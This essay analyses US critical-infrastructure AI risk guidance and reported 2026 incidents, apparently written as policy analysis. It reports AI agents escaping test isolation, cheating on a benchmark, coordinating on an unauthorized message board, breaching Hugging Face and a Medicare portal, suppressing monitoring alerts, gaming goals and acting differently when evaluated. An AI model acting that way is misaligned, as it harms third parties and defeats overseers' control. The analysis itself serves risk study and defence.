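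Summaries of the guidance, such as ExecutiveGov's, mention privilege, behavior and accountability risks. The full text has two more classes: design and configuration risks, and structural risks. Its scenarios are mostly set in offices, so the water utility examples below are illustrations.

*Privilege* risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. In the agencies' scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and approves payments under its trusted name. At a water utility, an agent that orders spare parts might still be able to change pump settings because an installer once gave it that permission. A contractor who is only allowed to file repair requests could then get a pump's pressure limit raised by writing a request that tells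 the agent to do it.

*Design and configuration* risks make such mistakes more likely. For instance, a system may check an agent's permissions only at startup and keep applying them after the manager has withdrawn them.

*Behavior* risks concern what the agent does with its access. It may satisfy the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. For example, an agent told to maximize a computer's running time might disable security updates to avoid restarts. At the utility, an agent told to reduce low-pressure alarms could lower the alarm limit without raising the pressure. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied this part of the guidance to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for a user. The assistant had bypassed the limit on advance bookings and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo what it had done.

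*Structural* risks come from connections between agents and tools. If one agent invents a reading, others may accept it and act on it, spreading a small error through the system.

*Accountability* risks make failures harder to investigate. A forecasting agent at the utility might predict low demand, a scheduling agent might then leave the pumps off, and a maintenance agent might take the spare pump out of service. When the town loses water pressure, each agent's log shows a reasonable response to its inputs. Investigators may be unable to reproduce the event because an agent can act differently when given the same instructions again.

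The five classes do not correspond one-to-one with the 2024 categories. Behavior risks include prompt injection and poisoned data, which DHS would call attacks targeting AI systems, but also shortcuts that the agent takes without any attacker, which DHS would call failures in design. Grouping these risks makes sense before deployment, since removing the ordering agent's access to pump settings protects the utility from both kinds. The grouping is less useful for deciding whether to call the police or the vendor. Accountability risks also make the 2024 scheme harder to apply, because DHS sorts events by whether there was an attacker, and an agent's logs may not reveal that.

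The agencies argue that organizations should manage AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity, because the boundary between AI risks and other computer risks is disappearing. This approach suits access controls and stolen passwords better than it suits an agent with a badly chosen goal, since a security team may have no reason to look at an agent that is using its own permissions.

### Introducing agents in steps

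The agencies advise organizations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to expand an agent's access and autonomy gradually. Organizations should keep evaluating the agent and withdraw access when it fails. They should also ask whether each task is needed, since dropping an unnecessary process is safer than automating it.

The utility might begin with an agent that reads maintenance records and drafts repair orders for a supervisor to approve. After some months it could let the agent order inexpensive parts by itself, still without access to the pump controllers. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and they should approve any costly or hard-to-reverse action before the agent takes it. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and refer it to a person. Guidance issued in July by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) on agents in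 cyber defense adds that staff need a way to interrupt or halt them.

A trial period provides only limited assurance. If an agent completes 300 supervised tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of a clean record (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 1,000 tasks a month, that rate would produce about ten serious errors a month. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which would make a clean record even weaker evidence. Gradual deployment limits the damage from early mistakes, but it can't establish that an agent is ready for a dangerous job.

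The guidance is somewhat inconsistent about such jobs. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they also note that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defense, and advise having several agents and a human jointly approve high-stakes actions. They were probably writing both for organizations that can still wait and for those that have already deployed agents. For the water utility, limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is the better rule.

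### CISA's 2030 strategy and Andersen's three areas

Neither the industrial guidance nor the agent guidance treats attacks using AI as a separate class. CISA now handles them mostly through its ordinary work against intruders, including the August and November 2026 warnings. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (June 2026) reported that a new presidential order on AI security had given CISA numerous tasks. Andersen described a coming directive that would ask agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws first, instead of installing every update as fast as possible, as CISA had previously urged. The change is sensible if AI helps attackers exploit flaws faster than a small staff can repair them all. But such directives bind only federal agencies, so private utilities don't have to follow them.

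*CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, the ten-page strategy CISA released on October 26, 2026, discusses AI only briefly. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*, CISA will lead national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, "including superintelligence and quantum computing". MeriTalk's *DOJ CIO Nikki Collier on Fighting Cyber Threats at Machine Speed* explains that the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

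CISA also promises to assess and quickly deploy new technologies that improve cyber defense, and to help operators modernize their operational technology and detect anomalies in it. These aims could lead to more AI in control rooms as well as more protection for it. Press accounts don't describe CISA dividing AI risk into categories. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) cites the trade publication Utility Dive's judgment that AI gets little attention in the strategy.

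CISA may still address AI failures that involve no attacker, even though the strategy gives "all-hazards" work lower priority. CISA says it will replace that approach with "risk-informed, consequence-based analysis", and a faulty model used at hundreds of utilities could have very large consequences. The plan for carrying out the strategy, due within 180 days, or by late April 2027, should make it clearer whether CISA will include such faults in its analysis.

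ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that Andersen has separately named three broad areas of AI security: securing AI models, using AI in cyber defense, and making sure organizations understand the governance and data risks of AI. He said CISA would be involved in all three. These areas describe the agency's work more than they classify risks, since using AI in cyber defense is not itself a risk.

Andersen's list resembles the one in CISA's *Roadmap for AI*, an earlier agency-wide plan that covered beneficial uses of AI in cybersecurity, protection of AI systems, and deterrence of malicious use. His list replaces malicious use with governance and data risks, though he has also warned that AI speeds up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Governance covers some of what DHS called failures in design and implementation, such as unclear responsibility for a model, but it does not clearly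 cover a forecast that fails in a drought.

### What replaced the 2024 guidelines

None of these documents formally replaces the April 2024 guidelines. The industrial guidance and the agent guidance both refer readers to NIST's framework, and the agent guidance also refers them to the industrial guidance, but neither lists the 2024 guidelines as a resource. Press accounts of the 2030 strategy mention no replacement. CISA and its partners have stopped building on the three categories, although no later document offers operators another scheme that covers all of them. A utility that followed only the newer advice would learn much more about installing AI safely, but would have to look elsewhere for guidance on attacks by people who use AI against it.

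The table compares the later divisions with the 2024 categories. The placements are an interpretation, since the agencies did not publish a comparison.

| Document or speaker | Attacks using AI | Attacks targeting AI systems | Failures in design and implementation | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS guidelines, April 2024 | A category | A category | A category | Starting point |
| Industrial guidance, December 2025 | Set aside | One of ten risks | Most of the other nine risks | Design failures split into specific engineering and staffing problems |
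| Agent guidance, May 2026 | No class of their own | Spread across five classes | Spread across the same five classes | Attacks and accidents grouped by where control of the agent breaks down |
| CISA 2030 strategy, October 2026 | Part of the work against intruders | Part of securing new technologies | No clear place | AI treated as one new technology among several |
| Andersen's three areas | No area of their own | Securing models | Partly under governance and data risks | AI added as a tool for defenders |

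## The 2026 agent incidents and what the schemes leave out

The May 2026 guidance on AI agents addresses organizations that choose to install them. That summer, the public learned that agents OpenAI and Anthropic were running in tests or training had broken into organizations that had never installed them. Nobody at either company had told the agents to attack those targets. CISA drew up its three categories in 2023 with human attackers and operators' own AI in mind, so these incidents are a good test of whether the scheme can cover a new kind of risk.

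### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

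The agents escaped their isolation, exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. As many as 700 took part, according to the Finnish outlet ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test.

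Tasks that may have had no solution caused much of the trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they reasoned that the grading software would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in did not improve any scores.

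One agent stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they note. Their work makes the public account less dependent on the company's word, but six days is a short time to study hundreds of agents. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations in which outsiders could run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

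### The Medicare statistics portal

An earlier break-in, on June 19 Australian time, came to light later. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, and that it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its "models took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

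OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12, during a review of past runs, but it did not notify the agency in charge of the portal until September 10, 83 days after the break-in. It e-mailed an address that the agency kept for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the message a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it nine days after the e-mail. Albanese criticized OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

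### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Prompted by OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Three models doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, a common form of hacking practice, had compromised real systems at three organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

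That is about one incident in 47,000 runs. The rate is low, but it is still a concern because developers run so many tests. If nothing changed, another 141,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one more incident.

### Later findings

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK, which cautions that the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appeared to single it out over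 a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

The complaint also says that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its isolation and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. In August the company had said that staff who received its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If this alert was in that group, OpenAI missed its target within a month of announcing it.

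### Can an AI agent be an attacker?

The DHS scheme covers harm to US critical infrastructure, and none of these incidents is known to have interrupted an essential service. Hugging Face arguably belongs to the information technology sector, the Medicare portal is Australian, and Anthropic's three organizations may not be infrastructure operators at all. But the same thing could happen to an American hospital or water utility, so how DHS would classify it still matters. DHS has not published a classification, so the ones here are an interpretation.

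CISA's definitions depend on whether there was an attacker. No person directed these intrusions, but the agents entered systems without permission. At Hugging Face, they used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to get in, which a security team would call an attack.

The case for classifying the incidents as "attacks using AI" is that the victim has to shut the intruder out, replace passwords and repair the flaw whoever is responsible. Hugging Face's staff could tell from the number of simultaneous attempts that this was no ordinary human attack, but they learned only later whose agents they were facing. On this reading, operators have to act. A utility in Hugging Face's position needs the precautions that CISA recommends against criminals with AI tools, and it can report the event through existing channels.

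However, CISA defines the category by people's use of AI. Its November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), concerns "cyber threat actors" who chose their targets. OpenAI's staff did not choose Hugging Face as a target, and the company said its models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", according to Fortune (2026). Intelligence about hostile groups and the threat of prison do not help prevent such an accident.

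There is also a dispute about who should pay for protection. California argues that governments, businesses and the public "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost" of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which let society live with a powerful technology. Their essay, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), was about AI in general. The comparison works better for products in public use than for private tests, since road users don't expect to share the road with a car whose brakes are still being tested.

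**The case for "failures in design and implementation"** rests on what caused the incidents. OpenAI found that its agents cheated, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without authorization and adopted goals from one another. It had also left out safeguards that it applies to its public products. In a later test, adding the software and instructions normally used with ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight, but they amount to an admission that it could have done better.

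OpenAI also had warnings. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A coalition of state attorneys general blames a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The criticism of testing is stronger than the criticism of deployment, since OpenAI never released the main model.

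The DHS definition fits these facts well. It includes unintended behavior and doesn't require the victim to own the AI, so on this reading the developer has to act.

| Incident | Task people had set | Main fault | Closest DHS category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exploit flaws in test software | Agents went beyond the task, isolation failed and staff missed warnings | Failure in design and implementation, though it looked like an attack to the victim |
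| Medicare portal | Research medical spending | The agent went beyond the task without the usual safeguards | Failure in design and implementation |
| Anthropic's tests | Complete hacking exercises | The test environment was connected to the internet | Failure in design and implementation, the clearest of the three |

The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also calls the Anthropic case a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. An AI system generated that label, which is not the OECD's official view.

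This classification has a practical weakness. Under the 2024 guidelines, operators should address design failures by listing their AI systems, testing them and keeping manual control, but a utility without AI would have nothing to list. Until 2026, such a utility seemed exposed only to attacks using AI, but another company's design failure can now reach it over the internet. DHS's November 2024 framework gives developers duties, but they are voluntary.

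**The case for a fourth category**, perhaps "unauthorized actions by AI agents", is that such events call for steps that neither existing category suggests. A victim needs to find out whose agent has broken in, because the developer can switch it off. The developer may also have a record of every file the agent opened, which a criminal would not hand over. Somebody also has to make sure the news reaches the right person, which did not happen in Australia. On this reading, developers, victims and governments all have to act.

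In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that, in separate voluntary guidance, agencies urge leading AI developers to strengthen the isolated environments where they test models.

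But a category for rogue agents could draw attention away from the people who built and ran them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a company culture that put growth first. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that showed agents could take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both accounts can be true, because a company can be responsible for an attack that none of its staff ordered.

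It therefore seems right to classify all three incidents as failures in design and implementation, provided that the record also names the developer and states that an AI agent carried out the intrusion. Anyone reading the record would then know whom to call, and the added details would not imply that nobody was at fault.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks gathered from other classifications, already records some of this information. Carroll's *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* explains that it classifies risks by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Classifying the 2026 incidents by timing would have identified tests as their source. Intent is harder to classify because the agents sought access deliberately, but their developers had not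 meant them to.

### What published critics objected to

Most published criticism of the federal approach came before these incidents and concerned how to put the guidance into practice. In October 2024, Crichton and colleagues reported that operators found the boundary between AI safety and AI security unclear and were often unsure how to use NIST's AI framework alongside its cybersecurity framework. They wanted the government to clarify what counts as an AI incident and which incidents to report, and suggested a central body to analyze safety and security problems across all sectors. Microsoft, which sells AI to many operators, funded the workshop behind their report, though these proposals don't obviously favor it.

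The Medicare case supports their point about reporting. OpenAI's message described a software vulnerability and went to an inbox for such reports. The agency's security team sensibly spent several days confirming the flaw, but the event was important to the government because an AI agent had exploited the flaw.

The five objections discussed next go beyond that criticism. They are independent analysis, and their numerical examples are invented.

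### AI systems that pursue unintended goals

DHS has one category for both AI models that make errors and AI agents that pursue unintended goals, although a precaution that works against the first may not work against the second. If a model forecasts too little water demand in a drought, an operator can start the pumps by hand and the tank fills. An agent that pursues an unintended goal may look for a way around whatever stops it. According to Scripps News, California's lawsuit notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

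Persistence is one reason. Take a barrier that stops 99% of attempts to get past it. An agent that tries once has a 1% chance of success, but after 100 independent attempts the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the agent has to pass both barriers in a single attempt, adding a second barrier of the same strength lowers its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts to about 1%. That chance is about 40% if the agent keeps its progress and can try each barrier 100 times. The message board at OpenAI made this worse by making one agent's discovery available to all the others.

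The best reply is that operators cannot change a model's goals, but they can limit its access, monitor its actions and keep a manual fallback. These measures help whatever the cause of the failure. DHS's broad definition also leaves room for failures that nobody foresaw in 2024. These points defend the category well, but they are a weaker defense of the advice that goes with it. An operator who tests an agent like a forecasting model will measure its error rate on ordinary tasks. The operator should also give the agent an impossible task, with the connections to real equipment removed, and see whether it stops.

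### Many operators, one model

The three categories don't account for how many operators depend on the same AI. For example, two regions might each have ten utilities that use AI models with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. In the first region, each utility uses a separate model, and the models fail independently. In the second, all ten utilities use the same model, so a failure affects all of them at once.

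| In a given year | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of utilities that fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.011% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

The chance that at least one of the ten independent models fails in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰. Both regions average the same number of failures, and a year without any failure is more likely with the shared model. But when the shared model fails, it fails at all ten utilities at once. If each region has enough emergency crews and tankers for two towns, the region with separate models will need more than that about once in 8,800 years, and the region with the shared model about once in 100 years.

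Sharing only part of the risk is still dangerous. If half of each utility's 1% chance of failure comes from a common model and half from its own equipment, the chance that all ten fail together is still at least 0.5%. Ten different models that run on one cloud provider's computers can also fail together if the provider fails.

Each manager in both regions would correctly report a 1% risk. Only someone who knows that all ten bought the same product can see the difference between the regions, and that could be the vendor or a federal agency. The first federal assessments could not have shown this difference, because they generally lacked likelihoods and DHS requested a separate assessment for each sector.

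DHS could reasonably reply that it told operators to find out where they depend on AI vendors, and that its November 2024 framework separated local harm from harm to a whole sector. A shared model may also be better. A large vendor can afford more testing, and if that cuts the yearly chance of failure to 0.1%, the average number of failures falls by 90%. A small town would then be right to buy the product. But three or more utilities would still fail together about once in 1,000 years, almost nine times as often as with ten independent models, so the state would need a plan for that.

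Buying from several vendors doesn't guarantee independence either. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, said that when his company tried to analyze the July attack with closed AI models, their safety restrictions blocked the work. It tried several models before turning to an open one that it could adapt and run itself, ETN reports. The restrictions worked as their developers intended. Hugging Face distributes open models, so Wolf has an interest in the lesson, but a defender still has a problem if several suppliers refuse the same request during an attack.

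### Failures that spread between sectors

AI in one sector can also harm a sector that uses none. For example, an electric utility's model could underestimate demand, causing a town to lose power at 5 p.m. If the water utility's tank is full and its pumps normally stay off until 10 p.m. to save money, nobody would notice a problem with the water for five hours. By then the tank would be down to its 500,000-gallon fire reserve, and the utility could not refill it without a generator. A hospital that needs water for cooling and cleaning might be in trouble by morning.

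DHS would classify the first event as a failure in design and implementation. It is less clear what the water utility or the hospital should record, since neither had a problem with its own AI. If they report an ordinary power cut, the forecasting error will look much less harmful than it was, and the electric utility will have too little reason to fix it.

The 2023 executive order partly addressed this by directing CISA to look for risks that cross sectors, and the November 2024 framework included cross-sector harm among its four levels. Both are sound in principle, but a useful assessment also has to describe how one failure leads to the next and how long each step takes. In the example, the essential fact is that the water supply has five hours before it begins to use its reserve, because that is how long officials have to find a generator. The central body that Crichton and colleagues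 proposed could collect such facts, but it would have much less opportunity now that the sector assessments are paused.

### Harm that builds up without a single event

Some harm builds up gradually, so an operator has no incident date to report. A scheduling model might save electricity by switching pumps on and off more often. If a utility has 12 pumps that cost $200,000 each and normally last 20 years, it spends an average of $120,000 a year on replacements. If the extra switching shortens their life to 15 years, the average rises to $160,000. The manager may praise the model for saving electricity while the added replacement cost appears in another budget.

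The loss of manual skills, which CISA and its partners warned of in 2025, is just as gradual. If the AI fails and operators struggle to run the plant by hand, an investigator may blame the model and overlook the operators' years without practice.

The DHS guidelines address slow change by mentioning over-reliance and poor maintenance, and by advising operators to keep testing AI after they install it. This approach works well for the pumps, because a utility that tracks their condition will notice the wear. It works less well where no single operator has the relevant data. If many utilities gradually lose the engineers who know how to work without AI, each may see one unfilled job, and none would have a reason to report an incident. A federal agency could track such changes with a yearly survey of exercises in manual operation, staffing and equipment life.

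### Harm to people's rights

AI can harm the people that infrastructure serves even when the infrastructure works properly. An electric utility might use a model to infer from meter readings how many people live in each home, then sell the results to landlords. Residents would lose some of their privacy, but the event would fit none of the three categories, because there is no attacker, the model is accurate and the power stays on.

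It would fit in the MIT repository. Carroll lists the repository's seven domains, which include privacy and security, discrimination, and socioeconomic and environmental harm, and applies the repository to critical infrastructure. But the database had grown to more than 1,000 risks, too many for a small utility to work through.

One defense of DHS is that privacy and civil rights laws already deal with such harm, and that a guide to keeping water and power running doesn't have to repeat them. The NIST framework, which the guidelines follow, also tells organizations to consider whom an AI system could affect. The November 2024 framework included widespread harm to rights at its highest level, but that level covers only national-scale harm, so a single utility that misused its customers' data would fall below it. The omission is defensible in advice about safety and security, as long as operators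 don't treat the three categories as a complete list of what they must check.

### Advice to operators or a theory of AI risk

The main defense against all these objections is that DHS was writing voluntary guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators, as the President had asked, and not trying to classify every risk from AI. It covered CBRN weapons and the duties of AI developers in separate documents. Three categories are also easy to remember, and the utilities that most needed the guidelines might not have read a scheme that tried to include every possible harm.

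This defense holds for much of what the guidelines leave out. A water utility cannot supervise an AI company's tests, and it would gain little from a chapter on how to isolate experimental models. Crichton and colleagues still described AI agents as "nascent" in late 2024, so it would be unfair to blame DHS for failing to predict the specific incidents of 2026. However, the executive order had named the evasion of human control as a danger, so the general idea was already available to the department.

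The defense works less well for risks that operators can do something about. A manager can ask a vendor how many neighboring utilities use the same model and arrange for help from a town that does not use it. She can also decide in advance whom to call if another company's agent enters her network. The guidelines were voluntary, but that does not explain why they should omit such advice, since an operator who chooses to follow them relies on them all the more.

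Before the categories became advice to operators, CISA gave them to federal agencies as headings for a national assessment of AI risk. An agency has responsibilities that a single utility does not, including dangers that are visible only across hundreds of operators. For a national assessment, the three headings needed at least two more questions: how many operators depend on the same system, and who outside the sector would be harmed if it failed.
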